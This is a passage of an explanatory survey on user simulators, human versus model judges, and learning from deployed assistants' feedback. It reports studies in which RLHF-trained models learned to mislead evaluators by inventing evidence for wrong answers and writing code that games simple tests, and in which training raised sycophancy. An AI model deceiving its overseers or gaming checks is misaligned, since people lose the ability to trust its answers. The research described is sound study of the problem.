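*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of people role-playing as users. Its framework, realsim, starts from 1,000 conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which someone spent at least four turns on one task. A model summarised each task, for example as creating a resume for a job as an accounts assistant. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

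People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when the researchers told it only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when they gave it an invented persona suited to the task. Simulated users also revealed more about their supposed families, pasts and plans than people did about theirs. Personas, which developers often add for realism, made this worse in all three models the researchers tested with them.

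The simulated users also made different requests. For job applications, people mostly asked the chatbot to write or change a document, whereas GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve one. Across all 16 subject areas, people most often wanted information or a finished text, while simulated users often wanted a method or an analysis. An assistant trained with GPT-4o-mini as its user would therefore get too much practice giving advice and not enough writing and editing.

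Simulated users also gave much more praise, but some of it may have been deserved, because they were talking to GPT-4o-mini while the people in these collections had mostly talked to older models.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, meals and gifts, and learning a skill. Except with gifts, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work one out step by step. The assistants were not always the same, which may have affected the later turns but is less likely to explain the requests for a full plan, since those came before the assistant had done much.

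### How varied real users are

Real users may bring more to a conversation than simulators do, but Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that a collection of real users isn't necessarily more varied than a synthetic one. They grouped WildChat's conversations by IP address to roughly identify users. They then had a model list lasting facts about each user, such as being a Java developer, and measured how much these lists differed in meaning between users.

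| Users | Average difference |
|---|---|
| CUPID (synthetic) | 0.649 |
| WildChat, random sample | 0.656 |
| PrefEval (synthetic) | 0.689 |
| PersonaLens (synthetic) | 0.706 |
| WildChat, selected 5,000 | 0.737 |

Many WildChat users asked only about programming or used the service briefly. A developer who collects conversations at random may therefore get thousands of similar requests for code, while the creators of a synthetic dataset can choose to simulate a nurse, a farmer and a retired judge.

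The selected 5,000 users were more varied than those in any of the synthetic sets, but this comparison isn't entirely fair. Zhang and colleagues chose those users partly for their differences from each other, and didn't select users from the synthetic sets in the same way. The result does show that a developer who looks for variety can find plenty of it in a large collection of real conversations.

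The measure also depends on the model extracting facts correctly. Annotators doubted or rejected more of the facts it took from real conversations than from synthetic ones. In one case, the model had concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French. Real users don't describe themselves as neatly as synthetic ones, which makes their variety harder to measure and harder for an assistant to use.

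### Training a model to play the user

Most of the simulators in these studies were assistant models prompted to act as users. Their post-training had taught them to be thorough, clear and cooperative, which users often aren't. Developers can instead train a model on what users wrote.

To build UserLM, Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise what the user was trying to do in each WildChat conversation, leaving out the details. They then fine-tuned a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict each user message from this summary and the conversation so far. They also trained it to produce a special token where the user had stopped replying, because assistant models rarely end a conversation when they play the user. About 344,000 conversations yielded just over a million training examples.

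The summary had to be vague because a model given everything the user said would only repeat it. Without any summary, though, developers couldn't direct the model to a task. Starting from a pretrained model also worked better than starting from a chat model, probably because the pretrained model hadn't already been trained to write like an assistant.

UserLM's opening messages were about as varied in wording as people's. On a measure of how little the messages in a sample overlap, UserLM's scored 94.6%, people's 94.0% and GPT-4o's 74.4%. UserLM was also harder to help than a simulated user played by GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the assistant in coding and mathematics tasks, the success rate was 57.4% with UserLM as the user and 74.6% with another GPT-4o.

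A confused simulator can also lower an agent's success rate, so a lower rate doesn't prove that the simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this confusion on τ-bench, where UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It scored 62.0 on their index, lower than most general-purpose models. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM's difficulty in following complex instructions.

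In Liu and colleagues' tests, UserLM came closest to people on most measures, including the kinds of requests it made. It had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, the source of some of the test conversations. Even so, it used a much narrower vocabulary than people did over whole conversations, and it failed to reproduce some of the ways people's messages vary by topic, such as expressing sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names.

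### Whether the assistant improves

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether more realistic simulated users lead to better assistants. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations of up to five turns. Two models judged each conversation with access to the simulated user's goal, while the assistant saw only the messages. Only the simulated user changed between copies, while the judges, their instructions and the training algorithm stayed the same.

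One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people talked to the assistants and chose between them.

People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Its reward had risen during training, so it had learned behavior that worked on the role-playing model but not on people. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the assistant trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time. The margin of error was about four points.

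Suh and colleagues also tested ways to make the role-playing model realistic that take fewer resources. They did this using WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat users, with other models as judges.

| Simulated user during training | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model with people's opening messages | 59.9% |
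| Role-playing model with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on people's messages | 68.4% |

Real opening messages helped but didn't close the gap, which suggests that how people follow up also matters. A larger role-playing model hardly improved the assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator, with 32 billion parameters, raised the win rate to 75.0%. WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator both draw on WildChat, so the benchmark probably favours that simulator. The preferences of the 283 people are therefore better evidence that the training helped.

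The advantage over the basic role-playing model was largest in creative writing, where the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements on the benchmark's checklists. It was also large in role-playing and editing. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike solving an equation, editing requires finding out what a particular writer wants.

This experiment supports both halves of the claim for open-ended tasks, although the assistant was very small by 2026 standards. A stronger assistant may already handle vague requests and abrupt replies well enough to gain less from such training.

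### What users don't write down

Even a complete record of someone's messages may leave out what they wanted. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) first trained user simulators on 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. They then added 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent their messages and what they thought of the responses. The simulators learned to precede each message with a thought that the assistant doesn't see.

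The researchers used another model to help identify 13 habits of real users in these conversations, such as adding requirements late, contradicting themselves or ignoring a request for clarification. The most common habit, about three times as frequent as the next, was judging a response by a standard the user had never mentioned. A simulator trained only on messages has to guess such standards, as InstructGPT's labelers did.

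Phan and colleagues trained agents in several environments with either their 9-billion-parameter simulator, MIMESIS, or GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested the agents with nine other simulated users. Agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5.

No people took part in that test, so it can't show that the agents became more useful to people. GPT-5.5 supplied rewards when the researchers trained the simulator, so models also helped to define realistic behaviour. The simulator had to act out one of the 13 habits in two thirds of the exercises designed to teach them, so the training may have prepared agents for unusually difficult users rather than typical ones.

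Newer general-purpose models don't seem to have solved the problem. Phan and colleagues report that an agent succeeded on 82% to 84% of τ-bench tasks when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. They give a success rate of 63.6% with people. Zhou and colleagues obtained that same figure with an older agent, so part of the larger gap may come from the newer agent being better.

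Training a simulator lets developers reuse human conversations many times, much as a reward model lets them reuse human judgements. But someone still has to collect the conversations, and they go out of date. The WildChat data that Suh and colleagues used comes from conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. People make different requests as they learn what newer assistants can do, and old conversations contain no examples of those requests. UserLM's trouble with τ-bench suggests that a simulator can also do poorly on tasks unlike those in its training data. Developers need new conversations with people to check whether a simulator still resembles the people it imitates.

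## Where human and model judgements of an answer differ

People and models can disagree about which of two responses is better. Lambert's rule is that human judgements are noisy and model judgements are biased, which is a reason to prefer human judgements only if people's mistakes are unrelated to one another.

### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

Suppose that one of two responses really is better, and that each labeler picks it 70% of the time, making mistakes that have nothing to do with anyone else's. A majority of three labelers is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

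$$0.7^3+3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3=0.784$$

The same calculation gives 83.7% for a majority of five and about 98% for a majority of 25. A model judge that is always wrong on the same 20% of comparisons would beat any single labeler and a majority of three, but asking it again wouldn't make it more accurate. Banerjee and colleagues polled their judge 32 times per pair, which removes the variation between its attempts but not its fixed errors.

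Developers seldom pay five people to judge one pair, and leave much of the averaging to the reward model.

The calculation fails when people make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons the worse response has an appealing feature, such as a confident tone, and people pick the better response only 30% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time in the remaining comparisons, each person is still right 70% of the time overall.

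| Judge | Unrelated mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Majority of five | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Very large group | Nearly 100% | 80.0% |
| Model judge, asked any number of times | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If labelers share a bias, even a huge crowd of them does no better than the model. Agreement rates can't be used to detect this problem. Two labelers would agree 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated and 66% if they shared the bias, so the group with the less accurate majority verdicts would look more reliable. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time, but we can't tell from that how often they were right.

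All of this assumes that one response is better for everyone. Two people who want different things from a conversation about religion can prefer different responses without either being wrong, and a majority vote then discards one of their preferences.

### PRISM and the people who came back

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much individual preferences matter by returning to people who had given judgements for the earlier PRISM project. That project recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in 2023 through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The British and American samples, of 300 people each, matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but the whole group leaned towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

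Each participant described themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then wrote their own opening messages, rated responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The project collected 68,371 ratings of 21 models in 8,011 conversations. Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, these people judged answers to their own messages by their own standards, and the dataset records who gave each rating.

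For the new experiment, Kirk and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that already had Meta's own preference tuning, and compared four versions:

- The original model.
- A pooled model, which they trained with DPO on everyone's ratings together.
- A personal model, which they trained on the same ratings along with a learned code for each participant. The code takes the place of ten tokens at the start of the prompt.
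- A prompted model, which got a written description of the participant. For some participants this covered only demographics, and for others it added GPT-4o's summary of their past preferences. Half the participants got a larger Llama model here.

In September 2025, 530 participants from 52 countries returned. Each took part in four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw a response from each of the four versions without knowing which was which, and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four versions for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

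| Model | Chosen after first response | Rating out of 100, compared with original | Weekly price people would pay, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The prices are hypothetical, since nobody had to pay. After the full conversations, the odds of being ranked first were 1.7 times as high for the personal model as for the original, and 1.6 times as high for the pooled model as for the original.

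The pooled model improved ratings by about three quarters as much as the personal model did. When participants chose between the two after the first response, they chose the personal model 53% of the time. The personal model's advantage was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the final rankings. These participants seem to have wanted mostly the same things in ordinary conversation. If they had wanted different things, a model trained on their average preferences might have pleased nobody.

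The small gap supports only limited conclusions. The average participant had supplied only about 46 ratings in 2023, which gave a model little data for learning one person's tastes. Kirk and colleagues also point out that returning participants may have raised the same subjects as before, in which case training on the pooled data had already adapted the model to them. The prompted model's poor result applies to small open models with simple prompts, and larger commercial systems may make better use of a written description.

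The experiment shows that people's ratings helped even a model that already had preference tuning, two years later. It doesn't show whether a model's ratings of the same PRISM responses would have worked as well, because Kirk and colleagues did not train a version on AI feedback.

### GPT-4o in each participant's place

They tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for the participants as judges. It received each person's demographics, stated values and description of the AI behaviour they wanted, and role-played that person in the same experiment. In one condition it read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

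In both conditions, the simulated rankings came close to people's overall preferences. Strength scores fitted to the simulated rankings correlated with those fitted to people's rankings at 0.99 in the first condition and 0.98 in the second, although high correlations are easy to get with only four models. GPT-4o put the models in the same order as people when it held its own conversations, but it put the pooled model ahead of the personal one when it read the participants' conversations.

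It did much worse for individual participants. The last row of this table compares each participant's ranking with their own ratings of the same conversations. The pair figures are approximate because they are converted from rank correlations and ignore ties.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite out of four | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, from its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
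| GPT-4o, from the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

A simulator can predict a group's overall preference while misjudging individuals. If 60% of people prefer model A, a judge that answers "A" for everyone identifies the overall winner but is wrong about 40% of the people. That may be enough for choosing which model to release, but it isn't enough for training a model to suit particular users or for finding out where users disagree.

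Much of GPT-4o's inaccuracy came from the order in which it read the conversations. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the first one listed best in 44.9% of cases and the last in 7.2%. People ranked the last one best in 28.6% of cases, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. Because the researchers shuffled the order each time, GPT-4o's bias made many single judgements wrong but largely cancelled out over 1,855 rounds.

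Shuffling the order of responses can't remove a preference for long ones, since length is part of the response itself. GPT-4o favoured longer responses and flattering ones about as strongly as people did. The one clear difference in taste was that people liked responses that acted like a friend, while GPT-4o, after its own conversations, did not. Replacing these participants with GPT-4o would have lost their individual preferences but kept their well-known biases towards length and flattery.

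The simulated participants also chose different subjects. They kept returning to general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration. The simulated participants' messages also varied far less from person to person, especially on emotional wellbeing. GPT-5.4 graded how natural the writing was on a 10-point scale, and people averaged 7.28 while GPT-4o averaged 2.27. Real participants hardly ever flattered the model, scoring 1.18 for sycophancy compared with 3.41 for GPT-4o.

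That difference changed how the conversations developed. With real people, when one side's message was more flattering, the other side's reply tended to be slightly more flattering too. With GPT-4o as the user, the model being tested became less flattering after the user flattered it. A developer who used these simulated users to test for escalating mutual flattery would have concluded that it didn't happen.

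GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and prompting a model with a written profile is a basic way to simulate someone. Simulators trained on people's messages might do better. But many published methods for personalising models rely on tests with prompted simulators of this kind.

### When the judges are experts

Predicting one person's taste from a short profile is hard for any judge. Experts on a technical question should have more in common, and a model may know as much about the subject as they do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models choose between proposals for AI safety research the same way experienced researchers do.

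Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers judged them, with four scoring each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs.

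Other researchers would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Often no single person had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs when it reasoned at length and on 48% when it reasoned briefly. Chance could explain the agreement rates of all the other models. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is clearer than the gaps between models.

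Some of the models' errors were consistent. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but when both proposals in a pair addressed the same question, the models' explanations relied on this 42% of the time. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If its overall accuracy of 60% covers the same 92 pairs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 that shared a question, while guessing would get half. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. More votes from the same judge would only have repeated the mistake, but a developer who knew its cause could correct much of it by changing the prompt.

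*TASTE* treats the researchers' opinions as the standard, but each researcher had only 150 minutes, including discussion, for 15 proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that about ten minutes per proposal is too little for a considered view, and that the models had few tokens and no web search. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see who was right, so a model that disagreed with the researchers did not necessarily judge worse.

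### What people reward by mistake

The argument from noise and bias depends on people's mistakes being mostly unrelated, but several experiments have found shared mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, and a different group to mark specific errors in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less, so a single preference score can hide them.

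The researchers then instructed models to write either in a cautious, uncertain way or with authority, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in normal ones, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more, and asking more crowdworkers would have made this wrong conclusion look more certain.

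A check in the first experiment suggests one cause. Crowdworkers sometimes saw a response that a model had written to a different request. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but no less accurate. Crowdworkers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request, yet they still marked more factual errors in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of a response influences their other judgements of it.

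People also like to hear that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that in comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. In their other tests, people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that confirmed a false belief to a correct one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, note that the responses people judged in those tests came from a model told to deceive, so the human result is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

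The PRISM participants rated responses in ordinary conversations, and training on those ratings still increased sycophancy. On a 10-point scale, GPT-5.4 graded the fine-tuned models half a point higher for sycophancy than the models without this training, 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 points higher for being specific. Among responses of equal length, participants' ratings out of 100 were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity. Multiplying these figures suggests that specificity added about twice as much to the ratings as sycophancy did. People were mostly rewarding something useful, but the training could not separate it from the sycophancy. OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale with an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025.

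One could reply that people are entitled to enjoy flattery, and that a method for learning preferences should respect this. Kirk and colleagues object that a rating given after a few minutes doesn't show what someone would want from months of use. Their experiment can't settle this because they did not follow participants afterwards. But a flattering answer that is false is a problem whatever its effect on wellbeing.

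### Training a model to be convincing

A labeler's bias does limited harm if it only makes some labels wrong, but more if reinforcement learning searches for responses that exploit it. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces such responses without any instruction or reward designed to encourage deception.

In their reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one learned from public votes on Chatbot Arena and the other from people's careful judgements of similar arguments. In a programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitated human evaluators in a pilot study, who had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

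People then judged outputs from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Rise in how often people approved the output | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% |
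| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate at either task. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model invented or selected evidence for its wrong answers and built consistent arguments around them. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed on other inputs.

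The conditions made people easy to mislead. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most readers need well over ten minutes to read. People had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming reward imitated human judgement, though it predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did. Both models were small, and today's developers would check this kind of program with a full set of tests. But the same conditions hold wherever labelers have too little time for a proper check and no program can do the check for them. Adding labelers would not help in those cases, because training teaches the model the arguments that persuade most of them.

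### What the remedies achieve

Hiring experts is the obvious response, and in the study by Hosking and colleagues careful checking did find errors that crowdworkers missed. Expertise helps less when the question is what is worth doing. The researchers in *TASTE* had between six months and four years of experience in the field, and at first they agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Discussion changed this only for the judgements they felt surest about:

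| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

These figures show how often each researcher agreed with the two who had not taken part in their discussion. Baig and colleagues found that discussion exposed simple causes of disagreement, such as a misread proposal, as well as real differences over which techniques would work. Keeping only the confident judgements after discussion raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but left only 65 of 353 comparisons. A training set filtered this way would be more reliable but contain few of the hard cases.

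Clearer guidelines are a less expensive way to improve human judgements. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of annotators would reduce the effect of first impressions on other judgements. Anthropic's experience with evasive answers suggests that defining the task better can change the result a good deal. But guidelines can't give labelers the time or knowledge to check a claim, and they replace some of the labelers' own preferences with the developer's. Once a rule is precise enough for 40 labelers to apply it the same way, a model can often apply it too, so developers need people least for the judgements they can specify best.

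Length is the easiest bias to measure, but it is hard to remove. PRISM instructed its models to keep responses under 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings. The models trained on those ratings still gave longer first responses than the original model, averaging 355 characters compared with 306. In the later experiment, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57, so 49 extra characters would multiply them by about 1.25. The pooled model's odds were 1.31 times the original's, and the personal model's were 1.46 times the original's. By this rough estimate, length could account for most of the pooled model's early advantage and just over half of the personal model's.

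When Kirk and colleagues statistically adjusted for answer length, the personal model kept a significant advantage, while the pooled model lost much of its advantage. Such adjustments make an evaluation more informative, but they can overcorrect because a longer answer is sometimes better. In an answer of around 50 words, for example, an extra sentence may contain the only concrete suggestion.

Models can also help people check answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to point out problems in code. For naturally occurring model errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and found about as many real bugs as it did alone. Such a critic gives a labeler something specific to verify,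 which is quicker than searching the whole program.

A checker has to work on errors that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on misleading answers that their training had unintentionally produced. It did no better than chance at finding them, although the same method had detected deliberately planted flaws in code almost perfectly.

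The last remedy is to send people only the comparisons that a model judge is likely to get wrong. Suppose again that the judge is wrong on a fixed 20% of comparisons, and that each labeler is right 70% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the other labelers'. Each human judgement costs $1, which is near the bottom of Lambert's range, and a majority of five people overrules the judge.

| Comparisons that five people judge | Labels that are right | Cost of human judgements per comparison |
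|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | $0 |
| 30%, at random | 81.1% | $1.50 |
| 30%, including all the judge's mistakes | 95.1% | $1.50 |
| All | 83.7% | $5.00 |

Having people judge a well-chosen 30% of cases and the model judge the rest works better than using either for every case, but choosing the 30% at random hardly helps. This fits the result of Banerjee and colleagues, who mixed the two sources without selecting cases and usually did worse than with the better source alone. If people are misled by the same responses as the model, as in the earlier example of shared mistakes, even the well-chosen 30% reaches only 82.7%.

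It is hard to know which comparisons to send to people. If a model judge changes its choice when the responses swap places, its judgement is clearly uncertain, and a developer can easily pass that comparison on. Swapping the responses doesn't reveal a consistent bias, so developers first need people to label a random sample to see which kinds of comparison produce disagreement.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated the choice of which pairs of answers people should judge. They collected human and model judgements of the same 10,000 pairs, then trained a program to predict which pairs would improve a reward model most if a person judged them. The resulting mixtures of human and model judgements produced better reward models than either kind alone. Human judgement helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

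## Learning from conversations with deployed assistants

People who use a deployed assistant usually need its answers, while hired labelers judge answers they have no use for. The developer can record users' reactions at almost no cost, but those reactions are hard to interpret.

### What each signal reveals

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. Developers have to infer implicit feedback from what users do next.

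| Signal | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user liked or disliked this answer | Why, and whether another answer would have been better |
| Choice between two answers | The user preferred one of them | Whether either was good, and how carefully the user read them |
| Correction | What the user thinks is wrong | Whether the user is right |
| Rephrased request | The first answer probably missed something | Whether the answer or the first wording was at fault |
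| Abandoned chat | Very little | Whether the user was satisfied or gave up |

A choice between two answers has the same form as a labeler's comparison, so a developer can use it directly to train a reward model or in DPO. A thumb applies to a single answer. One way to use thumbs is to train a model to predict them,

$$P(\text{thumbs up}\mid x,y)=\sigma\big(s(x,y)\big)$$

and to use the score $s$ as a reward. This score also depends on the request, since people may be more generous about holiday plans than about tax advice. That does little harm when the policy's answers to the same request compete with each other. It would do more if a developer paired a liked answer to one request with a disliked answer to another.

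User corrections carry the most information, but they can be unfair. In one WildChat exchange, a user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and then complained, "i said 2000 + word". The user misquoted the request, but the complaint shows that they meant 2,000 words as a minimum.

A user's silence is hard to interpret. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that only 1.25% of user messages in WildChat express praise or satisfaction, and they point out that satisfied users often just leave. A developer who counted every abandoned chat as a failure would therefore penalise many good answers.

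### Who gives feedback

Most answers get no rating, and the people who rate may differ from those who don't. In a made-up example, 1,000 people get a plain answer to a question and another 1,000 get a flattering one. The plain answer satisfies more people, but only 2% of those it satisfies click thumbs up, compared with 5% of those satisfied with the flattering answer. In both groups, 4% of dissatisfied people click thumbs down.

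| | Satisfied | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of ratings that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 700 | 14 | 12 | 54% |
| Flattering answer | 600 | 30 | 16 | 65% |

The flattering answer wins on ratings although it satisfied fewer people, and more ratings would not correct this.

Open feedback is also easier to manipulate than a hired team's judgements, because the developer doesn't choose who takes part. Suppose 100,000 people ask about a certain company, 1% of them rate the answer, and 70% of those ratings are positive. That gives 700 thumbs up and 300 down. An organised group of 500 people, equal to only 0.5% of those who asked, could turn the majority negative by each adding a thumbs down.

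Some users also want things that a developer shouldn't provide. If someone asks for dangerous instructions and the assistant refuses, their complaint is honest feedback, but training on it would make the assistant less likely to refuse. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more written feedback once they know that models learn from it. That would help developers, but it would also give people with an agenda more reason to try to influence the model through their feedback.

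### Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), a method for turning ordinary conversations into preference pairs. They started from WildChat and kept English conversations of at most ten turns, from users with three to 100 conversations. Users with more than 100 were often programs. A language model then selected the users who gave meaningful feedback.

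To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, so users' complaints are about answers that are no longer in the data. For example, someone who told ChatGPT that its essay was too short may now appear to be complaining about a long one.

The first version of RLHI uses follow-up messages that contain feedback:

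1. GPT-4o sorts users' follow-ups into new requests, further attempts at the same task with feedback, further attempts without it, and praise.
2. When a follow-up contains feedback, Llama revises its earlier answer accordingly. Its instructions are to keep to safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, and not to make the answer much longer unless the user asks.
3. The revised answer becomes the preferred response to the original request, and the earlier answer becomes the rejected one.
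4. A reward model scores both, and the program discards the pair if the revision scores lower. Further filters remove pairs that suggest an unclear request, such as those with a very short rejected answer.
5. The researchers train Llama on the remaining pairs with DPO, adding a short profile of the user to each prompt.

For example, a user asked for 20 summer camp themes and then wrote "give me 20 more make them creative". The model can learn from this to suggest more creative themes the first time.

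GPT-4o classified 26.5% of all user messages, and 83% of those after the fifth turn, as further attempts with feedback. But the category is broad. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how its social classes see the custom. The second question could be a complaint about the first answer or a sign of interest in it. GPT-4o had little chance of telling which it was, because its prompt contained both requests but not the answer between them.

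The profile lists up to five preferences about how the assistant should respond, which a model infers from the user's past messages. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% seemed to want full answers and 36% short ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% beginner-level ones.

The second version of RLHI handles requests that received no feedback. Llama generates 64 answers to each request, and an existing reward model scores them using the user's profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. The user supplies the request and the material for the profile, but the preference comes from the reward model.

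### How much the users' feedback added

The main test used 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each. OpenAI's o3 model compared each model's answers in a user's last five conversations with ChatGPT's original answers, using a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. The table shows how often o3 chose the new answer.

| Model | Fit to the user's profile | Following instructions | Overall |
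|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Trained on new answers written without the feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| RLHI, answers revised using feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Trained with the reward model but no profiles | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| RLHI, reward model with profiles | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Revising answers with user feedback raised the overall score by 19.5 points, but Llama gained 13.8 points by rewriting its answers without seeing the feedback. The feedback itself therefore accounts for about 6 points. Profiles added about 3 points to the overall score and 8 to the score for fit to the profile. The 8-point gain may be overstated, because the judge used a profile written with the same prompt as the profiles used in training.

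On AlpacaEval 2, where requests come with no user history, feedback made almost no difference. The length-corrected win rate was 35.2% with feedback and 34.7% without it. With the reward model, it was 77.9% with profiles and 77.0% without them.

Ten people also judged 50 randomly chosen turns each. They preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. This confirms that the training helped, but these people had not written the requests. They also did not compare RLHI with the models trained without feedback or profiles, so the evidence that users' own words made a difference comes entirely from model judges.

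Most of the improvement depended on using the reward model to filter which user reactions to learn from. For models that also received the user's profile when answering, training on revised answers raised the score by about 23 points with filtering, but only 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to poor requests, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts what the user asked for earlier.

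Results were also better with data from 1,268 people who had a few conversations each than with about the same amount from ten heavy users. This fits the idea that real conversations are valuable partly because many different people wrote them.

### What users think but don't type

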